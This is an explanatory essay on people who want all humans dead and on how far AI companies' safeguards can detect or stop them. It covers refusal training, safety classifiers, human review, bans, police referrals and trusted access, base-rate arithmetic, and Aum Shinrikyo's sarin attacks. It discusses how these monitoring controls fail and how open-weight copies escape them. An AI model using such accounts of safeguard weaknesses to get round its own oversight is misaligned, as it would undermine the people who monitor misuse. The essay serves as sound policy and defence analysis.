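# People who want everyone dead, and whether AI access controls can find or stop them

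## Who wants everyone dead, and what AI companies can watch and restrict

Omnicidal intent is the wish to cause the death of all humans. As far as anyone can tell, very few people have ever held it, and fewer still have tried to kill because of it. They matter to AI companies because a model that helps a scientist develop a vaccine might also help somebody who wants a pandemic, and because the company can, in principle, read what both of them write. To find people with omnicidal intent, a company would have to recognise perhaps a handful of them among a very large number of users. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

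It is a reasonable guess that a few people want everyone dead. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue in *Existential Terrorism* that among roughly 8 billion people, with all their beliefs, delusions and personal injuries, it is "almost certain" that a few will settle on exterminating humanity. Nobody can derive a count from that argument. They also find that such people have always wanted to do far more than they were able to, and they rate the chance of terrorists causing existential harm as extremely low in the near to medium term. One reason is that a lone individual would find it much harder than a group, but the members of a group would mostly have to share the motive, which few ideologies supply.

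AI might weaken that protection if a model could do the work of the missing colleagues. This help is called uplift, measured as how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available sources. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's own assessments found its Claude Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology.

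### What counts as omnicidal intent

Definitions of "omnicidal" differ slightly. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, call an event omnicidal if it kills all or almost all humans. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, uses "omnicidal agent" for a person who wants every other human on the planet to die. If that person is also willing to die, the result is what Torres calls "true omnicide", in which nobody is left.

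Some groups count as omnicidal only if the definition includes those who want to kill almost everyone. RISE, a radical environmental group that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected its own faithful to survive.

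Genocide is easier to distinguish from wanting everyone dead, because its perpetrators want to destroy one people and generally expect their own to survive. SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an account of a 2023 Stanford conference, reports a talk in which Torres noted that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were responsible for the largest mass killings in history, but none of them sought to end all human life. Most terrorists don't seek that either. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

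Ordinary mass murder is harder to separate from a wish to kill everyone, because some killers write as if they hated everyone. Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind, according to *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026). Torres proposes asking whether such a person would press a button that killed everybody, and thinks Harris and his accomplice plausibly would have. That may be right, but nobody can check it, and revenge on school bullies seems to have been the deeper motive. US law enforcement uses the category "nihilistic violent extremism" for violence driven by hatred of society rather than a political programme. People in that category can kill a great many others without wanting humanity to end.

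Suicidal despair is a wish only for one's own death. Some philosophical positions sound similar. Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, and promortalism is the view that it is better to die than to go on living. Efilism (from "life" spelled backwards) goes furthest, holding that all sentient life should end because it suffers. People can hold or argue for any of these views without planning to harm anyone. Supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement even want humanity to go extinct, because they think the planet would be better off without people, but they reject violence and coercion.

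Many religious believers expect God to end the world. In a 2010 Pew Research Center poll that Torres cites, 41 per cent of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Kallenborn and Ackerman say the danger comes from believers who think they must bring on the catastrophe themselves, while the rest prepare and wait. Even among armed groups, talk of the apocalypse is weak evidence of a wish to cause one. FJehn cites a 2020 paper in which Meggitt warns that the label "apocalyptic terrorist" includes the wrong people. Groups such as ISIS argue internally about end-times doctrine and use it for recruitment or bargaining when it suits them.

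### Four aims, and why motives are a separate matter

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts dangerous people by the outcome they want. There are four possible aims, and real people can illustrate each:

1. Killing a large part of the human population. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself at the press of a button "if it meant millions of people would die".
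2. Destroying civilisation. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted industrial society to collapse and did not seek extinction.
3. Setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war. James Ellison, who led a far-right American militia, believed that a race war would have to come before the Second Coming of Christ.
4. Causing human extinction. The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front describes humankind as a "virus" to be expunged from the planet.

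Many dangerous people have only one of these as their final goal, though a person can have several. Only the fourth is omnicidal intent in the strict sense.

Torres treats aims as largely independent of motives. Linkola, Kaczynski and the Gaia Liberation Front all objected to what modern humans do to nature, but they wanted three different things to happen. People with different motives can also share an aim. The Gaia Liberation Front wants extinction for the planet's sake, while a strong negative utilitarian, for whom morality is only about reducing suffering, could want it out of something like pity. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised that possibility in 1958, with his "benevolent world-exploder", as an objection to negative utilitarianism. As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any violent group or individual explicitly adopt the view as a platform.

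They argue that knowing the motives helps police and intelligence agencies decide whom to look at. It seems to help an AI company less. A filter for radical environmentalism would flag many peaceful people, and a filter for talk of extinction would have missed Kaczynski. When the company only has to decide whether to answer a dangerous request, it does not need to know the user's aim or motive, because a refusal works equally well against all four aims. Intent starts to matter when someone must decide whether the user is dangerous.

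### What a company can do

Access controls are all the measures an AI company uses to decide who gets which help. Some depend on usage monitoring, in which software and human reviewers look for misuse in what users write to a model.

The earliest control comes before release, when the company trains the model to refuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to turn down requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering factual, historical and preventive questions without operational detail. Whether the model refuses depends on the request and the surrounding conversation, including the user's stated purpose, which the model usually has no way to check.

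Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and flag or block those in a restricted category. On Anthropic's Fable models, they run on every request. They also check files, web search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. When the biology classifier flags something, the request normally goes to Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities.

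The classifier mostly detects subject matter. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Two people can ask the same question about a toxin for opposite reasons, so Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests, but left professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology restricted. Blocking by subject can stop a poisoner the company hasn't identified, but it also stops toxicologists.

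At OpenAI, automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then read it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it does this because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without fully identifying the user's intent. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a related method for potentially harmful cyber activity, called hierarchical summarisation. Software summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for problems that only show at the account level.

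If reviewers find a serious breach, the company can ban the user. OpenAI disables the account, may ban the same person's other accounts, and tries to detect new ones. Users can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* says that between January and June 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 per cent of appeals. These totals cover every kind of breach, including breaches of the rules on where Claude is available, and most banned users never appealed, so the percentage doesn't measure how accurately Anthropic spots violent people.

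A few cases go further and lead to a referral, which is a report about a user that the company sends to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI makes one when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. The user does not have to have specified a target, a means and a time. Threat assessors call an attacker's disclosure of intent to others before an attack "leakage", and chat logs are a fairly new place to find it. OpenAI usually directs users who may harm themselves to crisis services and trusted people, so a reviewer who mistakes despair for a threat could send the police to someone who needed crisis support.

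The word "imminent" also fits omnicidal intent rather badly, because someone who sincerely wants everyone dead but has no means of killing them may never meet that standard.

Monitoring of this kind follows accounts, and one person can open several. Identity checks tie an account to a person. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells users who are asked to verify their identity to have a physical government photo ID ready, and says they may also need to take a live selfie. Anthropic uses these checks for certain capabilities and as part of its safety and integrity measures. The checks confirm identity but not intent, so someone planning mass murder can pass with a valid passport.

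The last control is trusted access, a programme that gives vetted people or organisations fewer restrictions than the public. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 for general use and as Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also cover insider risk, with channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who oversees use, and the customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI vets the organisation and leaves much of the monitoring of individual scientists to their employer. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction"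 for some researchers outside such programmes.

### Ways of being wrong

Every one of these controls makes mistakes, and four terms are enough to describe them. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive | A harmless person or request that a control flags or blocks | A novelist loses her account over a villain's monologue |
| False negative | A harmful person or request that a control misses | A man planning an attack asks only dull questions, and no filter reacts |
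| Base rate | The share of a population that has the trait, before any testing | Ten would-be attackers among ten million users: one in a million |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are real | Reviewers open 200 flagged accounts and find one real threat: 0.5 per cent |

Precision depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the filter, so even a good filter can have low precision when used to find a very rare kind of person.

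Companies also do not always count errors by whether the person blocked was dangerous. Anthropic defines a false positive for its biology classifier as a block on content outside the restricted category. An honest virologist's professional question falls inside that category, so blocking it counts as correct, even though it would be a false positive in a test of whether AI companies can tell dangerous people from harmless ones. A classifier can therefore have a low published error rate and still block many people who meant no harm.

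Nearly all of this assumes that the company runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy privately, and the developer sees no requests and has no account to ban. The copy comes with its refusal training, but the developer can't stop anyone from altering it.

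## The arithmetic of a very small share

How much danger a few people with omnicidal intent pose depends on what they can get hold of. Torres calls this the "agent-tool coupling", meaning that it takes both a dangerous technology and someone who uses it to do much harm. Torres imagines two worlds. In the first, almost everyone has access to weapons that could end the world, but the people are peaceful. In the second, there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population can get to it, but the people are psychopaths. Someone who counted only the weapons would make the bad mistake of choosing to live in the second world.

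Most people are peaceful but a few are not, so it matters how many people have access. Torres expects dual-use technology to become more powerful and easier to obtain, and uses invented numbers to illustrate the risk. Suppose 500 people out of 10 billion have a button that destroys the world, and each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in a given decade. The chance that nobody presses it in that decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1 per cent. Torres meant this as a warning about accidents, but the same calculation applies to people who would press the button on purpose.

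### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "apocalyptic residual" for the part of the population that would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. He thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, and civilisation would have collapsed even though no single attacker could have ended it. If one small bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities might survive. But if the same five people could spend that year making something that killed billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

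Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and that no punishment would deter them. In a population of 8.2 billion, that is more than 8,200 people. He has no data for this figure. He infers it from the variety of human character, as Kallenborn and Ackerman do when they argue that a few people must want humanity gone. Besides people with omnicidal intent, the residual includes extortionists, people who want revenge, and people who would cause devastation just to see what happened. Bostrom also counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, which is well short of extinction.

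Bostrom thinks halving the residual would cut the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be or how many willing users it would take to bring civilisation down. It could be one person, ten, or thousands. If one is enough, it makes no difference whether there are 8,000 candidates or 4,000. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four powers of ten. Halving the residual moves it down that scale by about 0.3 of a power (the logarithm of 2), or 7.5 per cent of the range.

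That counts against a proposal by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who suggested in a reply to Bostrom that societies shrink the residual through deradicalisation. Bostrom makes an exception for the first few years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants for those jobs could then reduce the risk noticeably. Trusted access programmes for AI work on much the same principle.

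### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 1 person in 10 million, out of 8.2 billion, wants everyone dead. That makes 820 people. If 1 per cent of them ever act on the wish, there are about 8 attackers. If each attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077, or about 8 per cent.

More generally, with *N* people, a share *w* who hold the wish, a share *a* of those who act, and a chance *s* that each attacker succeeds, the chance of at least one success is

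1 − (1 − *s*)^(*N* × *w* × *a*).

As long as the result is small, it is close to the product of the four factors, so making any one of them ten times smaller makes the result about ten times smaller. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Change to the example | Attackers | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 8 | 1% | 8% |
| 1 person in a million holds the wish | 82 | 1% | 56% |
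| 10 per cent of those people act | 82 | 1% | 56% |
| Each attacker is ten times likelier to succeed | 8 | 10% | 57% |
| Each attacker is about 700 times less likely to succeed | 8 | 0.0014% | 0.01% |

In practice, the chance of success matters most, because estimates of it differ the most. The figure in the last row comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), which extrapolated from a power law to estimate a 0.000014 chance that a given biological attack kills more than 5 billion people. The blog post *Exaggerating the risks part 13* finds little credible support even for this paper's estimates. It makes the same complaint about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, but the question is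 far from settled.

Of the four factors, only the size of the population is known. Researchers can at least ask people in surveys whether they want everyone dead, and they can count the attackers on record. But nobody can observe how often attempts to kill everyone succeed because, as Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, a success would leave no one alive to study it. Researchers can study only failed attempts, and a successful one might look quite different.

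The example also leaves out time. If 8 new attackers came along every decade, there would be 80 in a century, and the chance of at least one success would be about 55 per cent.

The formula also treats the eight attempts as independent, although all eight attackers have the same technology available. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that this technology makes success certain, and a 99 per cent chance that it makes success impossible. Each attacker still has a 1 per cent chance, but they all succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 per cent rather than 8. The true figure is presumably somewhere between the two.

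This affects what an AI company should prioritise. Refusing dangerous requests lowers every attacker's chance of success, including those nobody has noticed, while banning or reporting dangerous users lowers the number of attackers. In the original example, halving either the chance of success or the number of attackers roughly halves the risk. In the all-or-nothing version, a company could stop seven of the eight attackers and the risk would still be 1 per cent. Bostrom's estimate for halving the residual is much closer to the all-or-nothing version.

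### Which attackers could succeed

The chance of success surely differs greatly between a lone amateur and a well-funded laboratory. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model this difference for biological risk by treating an attack as a chain of steps. As FJehn explains, an attacker would need to have an idea, carry it out, test it and avoid capture. Failing at any step ends the attempt. In the model, an actor's chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest to close to one for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

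Sandberg and Nelson find that if a biological event happened, a powerful person or organisation would probably be behind it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. In a simplified illustration with invented numbers, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing any step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 strong actors |
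| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

The ten strong actors are the more likely source of a catastrophe if it takes four or more steps, but the weak actors are more likely if it takes three or fewer. In Sandberg and Nelson's own model, weaker actors can also quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of necessary steps falls.

AI could shorten the chain or make the steps easier. In the six-step case, doubling the weak actors' chance of success at each step, from 10 to 20 per cent, multiplies their expected successes by 64, while doubling it at only one step doubles them. Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps are unequal, the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds. An AI model that helped only with the easy steps would therefore add little.

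Michael Montague's *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) argues that one step is vastly harder than all the others and that AI does not remove it. He concludes that only actors who have large resources and intend harm could cause a global biological catastrophe. He would rather have intelligence agencies look for traces of big weapons programmes than put access controls on large numbers of people. If he is right, restrictions on ordinary chatbot users do very little to prevent the worst outcomes, though they might still prevent smaller attacks.

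A forum post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, takes the opposite view, that most of the risk comes from poorly resourced groups and individuals. It argues that many of them would be motivated if the technology were widely available, and that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble so far mostly because the technology was lacking. The post warns against taking the numbers too literally. The risk-chain model can't settle this disagreement, because it gives Montague's answer if a very hard step remains and the forum post's answer if the steps become few and easy.

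Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, the co-author of the risk-chain model, warn that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes their warning in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

States have far more power than any cult, but their leaders generally want to survive. The worrying case would be someone who wants everyone dead and works inside a powerful institution. FJehn reads the model roughly this way and attributes most of the present risk from malicious actors to their positions in institutions that concentrate resources. A scientist in such a position would have a real affiliation and a plausible research purpose, and might well pass the vetting for trusted access.

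### The case that success is extremely unlikely

Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that some people have the motive, but they argue against worrying much in the near to medium term because of limits on what those people could do. They distinguish three routes by which terrorists might end humanity or civilisation, and ask how much capability each would require and how much each would depend on circumstances outside the terrorists' control.

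The first route is an attack. Among existing weapons, Kallenborn and Ackerman regard only biological ones as even plausibly within the power of terrorists acting on their own. Even then, older techniques would probably not overcome the natural limits on disease and society's ability to respond. Newer biotechnology might, but they report that experts disagree about how soon. Terrorists could not plausibly acquire enough nuclear weapons, so they would have to provoke states into using theirs. That would depend on political and military leaders reacting in particular ways during an already tense crisis. Kallenborn and Ackerman also consider artificial superintelligence and self-replicating machines, but neither existed in 2023, so they put the immediate risk from both at zero.

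The second route, which they call an existential spoiler, is to sabotage a defence against some other catastrophe. Terrorists with modest skills might disrupt a mission to deflect an asteroid, but this would matter only if a large asteroid were on its way and there were no time for another attempt. In the third route, which they call systemic harm, an attack leads governments to neglect or worsen a different danger. The terrorists may not intend this, and the other disaster would still have to happen.

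A group with little capability would need rare circumstances to succeed, and the route that depends less on circumstances requires expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with a state sponsor. It is also difficult to find collaborators who want everyone dead, so "extremely low" seems a fair description of the likelihood in 2023.

The argument from circumstances hardly depends on the technology of 2023, because no AI model can send an asteroid toward Earth.

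The argument from expertise depends heavily on it, as Kallenborn and Ackerman acknowledge when they name AI and rapid prototyping as advances that may lower the barriers considerably. In a shorter version of their case, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, they call the likelihood "quite low" but add "at least for now", and warn that technologies can change rapidly. Technologies have since changed, and given the uplift in biology that Anthropic found with Fable 5, the expertise argument deserves less weight in late 2026 than it did when they wrote it.

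The argument about resources has weakened less, because a chatbot can give advice but does not supply a laboratory or a way of avoiding the police. The argument about like-minded colleagues holds only as long as the work takes several people. Better technology can also help the defenders, for instance by detecting outbreaks sooner, so some barriers could rise while others fall.

Kallenborn and Ackerman's conclusion is compatible with Bostrom's hypothesis. They judge what terrorists could do with the tools of the next few years, while Bostrom asks what would happen if a far easier tool appeared. In the worked example, they would differ almost entirely on the value of *s*, the chance that each attacker succeeds.

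An attacker can have a very low chance of killing everyone but a much higher chance of killing many people. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. It equates this to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which works out at an average of roughly 1.4 million per additional epidemic. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty. Someone who set out to kill everyone could kill thousands of times fewer people than intended and still cause one of the worst attacks in history.

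### How many flagged people would be dangerous

Suppose an AI company decides to look for the dangerous people themselves. Its problem is that nearly everyone it examines is harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision of a filter:

precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of dangerous users the filter flags, and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of harmless users it flags.

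An imaginary company has 1 billion users, of whom 1 in a million is dangerous. Its filter flags 90 per cent of dangerous users and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Staff review every flagged user and keep the flag on 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 1,000 | about 1 billion | 0.0001% |
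| After the filter | 900 | about 1 million | 0.09% |
| After the review | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% |

The filter is very good by most standards, since a flag multiplies the odds that a user is dangerous by 900. But those odds started at one in a million, so the filter still flags more than 1,100 harmless people for each dangerous one. The review multiplies the odds by another 90, which leaves about 12 harmless people for each dangerous one. By this point the company has also missed 190 of the 1,000 dangerous people. To reach a precision of 50 per cent, the two stages together would have to multiply the odds by a million, but they multiply them by only 81,000.

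Reviewing a million cases at ten minutes each would also take one person more than ninety years of full-time work.

One in a million is roughly Bostrom's guess, and it is a high estimate of the share of people with omnicidal intent. At the earlier example's rate of 1 in 10 million, the company would have 100 such users and would end up with 81 of them among the same 10,000 harmless people, a precision of 0.8 per cent. It should expect only about one of its billion users ever to act on that intent.

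The result also depends on whether the false positive rate is measured per user, as in the example, or per conversation. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of conversations, and each harmless user had 100 conversations, about 9.5 per cent of harmless users, or 95 million people, would be flagged at least once. The real number would be lower if the same users kept setting off the filter, which seems likely because someone who writes horror stories will probably write more than one.

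The 7.5 per cent is probably too optimistic, because the filter and the reviewer often judge the same words, so their errors are not independent. If a novelist writes a murderer convincing enough to set off the filter, a tired reviewer may be misled too. The harmless people who reach the second stage are the ones who look most dangerous, so a reviewer who wrongly keeps 1 per cent of ordinary users might wrongly keep 10 per cent of these. That would leave about 100,000 harmless people and a precision of 0.8 per cent. The calculation is right only if the company measures the reviewer's error rate on people the filter has already flagged.

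Missed cases can overlap in the same way. Someone who never writes anything alarming gets past the filter, and would probably have got past the reviewer too. But the dangerous people the filter catches tend to be the obvious ones, so the reviewer may keep more than 90 per cent of them. A second stage helps most when it brings in new evidence, such as the wider context that OpenAI's reviewers read, and much less when it only rereads the flagged message.

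Whether a precision of 0.09 or 7.5 per cent is good enough depends on what the company does next. A response is worthwhile if it does more good in the real cases than harm in the false ones. After the filter alone, the good done by stopping one dangerous person has to outweigh the harm of more than 1,100 mistakes. That may be acceptable if a mistake means that a weaker model answers a biology student's question. After the review, the good has to outweigh the harm of about 12 mistakes. But if the response is a referral to the police, the company would make 10,000 mistaken referrals, each of which could send officers to the door of someone who wrote a dark story or was in despair.

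Bostrom describes a society that locks up a hundred innocent people for every plotter, which is a precision of about 1 per cent. He expects the public to support this strongly, but only in his scenario where nuclear weapons are easy to make, and only after several great cities have been destroyed. In a note, he mentions a milder policy of keeping people under such weak suspicion away from the necessary equipment and materials. An AI company that withholds certain answers does something similar, with far less harm to the suspects.

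Most people who want everyone dead would never act, and most who did would fail. If "dangerous" means holding the wish, and the shares from the earlier example apply, a person who remains after the review has about a 1 in 130,000 chance of both acting and succeeding. Multiplied by the number of people alive, even that chance could seem to justify any number of mistaken police visits, or almost anything else. Kallenborn and Ackerman recognize the danger of this reasoning. They ask whether a state that believed humanity's survival was at risk would feel entitled to torture or genocide, and whether another might use the threat as a pretext. The calculation should also include only the protection that a visit adds. If the company has already refused to help, a visit protects people only from what the user might do without the model.

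## What Aum Shinrikyo wanted, did and failed to do

Very few real cases can be used to check estimates of what a determined group could do, and Aum Shinrikyo is the most complete of them. It had money, trained scientists and a leader who talked constantly about the end of the world. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive that anyone has uncovered outside a state. As far as anyone can tell, that programme harmed nobody. The group's chemical weapons did kill people, though far fewer than they might have.

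### From yoga school to nerve agent

The founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, grew up partially sighted in a poor family in southern Japan and later sold herbal remedies in Tokyo. In 1984 he started a yoga and meditation group with fifteen followers. He took the name Shoko Asahara and in 1987 renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he at first taught that materialism and bad karma were leading the world to catastrophe, but that Aum could prevent it peacefully if enough people became enlightened. He wanted 30,000 advanced practitioners, but Aum had perhaps 10,000 members in Japan at its peak, and by 1995 only about 1,100 of them had renounced ordinary life to live in its communes.

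The violence started inside the group. In autumn 1988 a follower died during ascetic training, and the leaders hid the death to avoid a scandal. When Shuji Taguchi, a disciple who had helped hide it, decided to leave and speak out, Asahara had him killed. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son.

Three months later Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a report by the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites former members who said he was confident of winning. He received about 1,700 of roughly 500,000 votes, and apparently not even all his followers voted for him. Asahara blamed a conspiracy. That spring he told a seminar on Ishigaki island that a global apocalypse was now inevitable and that only those who followed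 his teachings would survive. Aum began building weapons laboratories at about the same time. The group had already murdered four people before the election, so the many accounts that treat the election as the turning point are probably right only about the weapons.

Aum attempted biological attacks in 1990 and 1993, and all of them failed. In 1992 it sent members to Zaire to look for the Ebola virus. From 1993 it made sarin, a nerve agent. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule on a land case against the group. All three judges fell ill and the court postponed its decision. The attack killed seven people and injured more than 500, although The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* (2018) counts eight dead.

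During the morning rush hour on 20 March 1995, Aum members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains that were due to meet at Kasumigaseki, the station for the government district. Senate staff counted 12 dead that autumn, most later accounts give 13, and The Independent now gives at least 14. More than 5,000 other people fell ill.

Police raided Aum's premises two days later and had arrested almost 400 members by September. Members still at large tried and failed to carry out more chemical attacks on stations in May and July. In 2004, after a trial of nearly eight years, a Tokyo court convicted Asahara on 13 counts involving 27 deaths, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *The guru's role in murder* (2004). Japan executed him and twelve of his followers in July 2018. The remaining believers have renounced violence and split into successor groups. The state keeps these groups under surveillance,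 partly because Asahara still influences them, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2022).

### A war with survivors

The best evidence for calling Aum omnicidal comes from Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who interviewed former members. Speaking to Lawrence Shainberg while Asahara was on trial, Lifton described a "world-hating vision of religion" in which everyone had to die so that the world could be pure. He said Asahara pressed this view harder as he became more unstable, though not everybody in Aum believed it in such stark terms. Lifton also said the group had planned a far larger sarin attack on Tokyo for November 1995, meant to start a third world war.

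Yet several former members described to Lifton the same vision of what would follow, in which cities burned and fell into the sea while a small group of Aum practitioners went on meditating in a quiet corner. They expected to lead whatever came next.

Asahara's own statements also mostly suggest that he expected some people to survive. In a 1993 book he predicted that nine out of ten people in Japan's large cities would die. In another that year he wrote that the world's population would "shrink markedly". A few days after the subway attack he named reviving the nation after its collapse as one of Aum's goals. In 1994 Aum set up its own government, with 22 ministries and Asahara as "sacred ruler", which suggests that he expected there to be people left to govern. Two months before the subway attack, Aum used one of its magazines to declare war on a "world shadow government" on behalf of "the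 earth's 5.5 billion people". In an antisemitic fantasy, it accused Jews of plotting to reduce the world's population by three billion. Aum's propaganda therefore presented mass killing on that scale as a crime its enemies were planning.

Aum therefore doesn't fit the strict sense of "omnicidal". Asahara seems to have wanted an apocalyptic war that his believers would survive, which is the third of Torres's four aims. Kallenborn and Ackerman put Aum under "cathartic utopianism", the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. The looser definition, which covers killing almost everyone, fits only if Asahara planned to carry out his most extreme preaching.

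There is some doubt even about the war. *Death sentence for leader of doomsday cult*, in The Irish Times, reports that the judge who sentenced Asahara also spoke of a plan for a huge sarin attack on Tokyo, but thought its purpose was to make Asahara "king of the capital". The sarin attacks Aum carried out had even narrower purposes. In Matsumoto it wanted to stop a verdict, and in Tokyo it most likely wanted to disrupt a police raid it knew was coming. Those two attacks alone might suggest that Aum was a criminal organisation defending itself with unusual weapons. Asahara could have settled the matter, but he refused to answer questions at his trial.

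Wanting some people to survive can be a weak restraint on a group. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that people who hope to repopulate the Earth have a reason not to make it uninhabitable. Yet Aum went looking for Ebola while promising its own members salvation.

### How believers came to kill

Aum justified its killings with a doctrine called *poa*. Asahara took the idea from Tibetan Buddhism, where it means helping a person's consciousness towards a better rebirth at death. The *poa* rituals he performed for dead members and their relatives were not violent.

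Asahara changed the meaning when Taguchi threatened to go to the police. He reasoned that damaging Aum's mission would give Taguchi so much bad karma that Taguchi would spend aeons in hell, and that killing him first would save him from that. Asahara then used the same argument for Sakamoto. It could be applied to any outsider, because Aum also taught that everyone living in the material world was collecting bad karma and heading for the hells. They would all benefit from dying at the hands of a spiritually advanced person. Aum's own members were the exception, which is another reason to think that the doctrine stopped short of killing everyone.

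The word *poa* also disguised orders to kill. At Asahara's trial, his lawyers argued that it meant raising a person to a higher spiritual level, but the court decided that it was code for "kill". Aum had used the word both ways at different times, so anyone who intercepted an order to perform *poa* would have had to know which meaning the speaker intended.

Tomomasa Nakagawa, a qualified doctor, said he felt elated when Asahara chose him to help kill Sakamoto, because it meant he had reached a high spiritual level. Fair Observer's *Aum Shinrikyo’s Spiritual Journey From Meditation to Mass Murder* (2015) uses his case to argue against the popular explanation that Asahara brainwashed his followers. Groups that recruit as Aum did lose most of their recruits quickly, which would be strange if they could control minds. On this account, the killers were sincere believers who helped develop the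 doctrine, partly because it gave them power over life and death. Lifton puts more weight on Asahara's control, describing disciples who wanted to merge with their guru and believed he governed their past, present and future lives. The two accounts overlap more than they conflict, and both allow for coercion, since Aum kidnapped members who tried to leave.

Bleek's explanation is less religious. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes themselves. Each crime made the next one easier, and made leaving harder because by then they were all guilty of something. Rivalry also contributed, as senior disciples suggested targets to win Asahara's favour.

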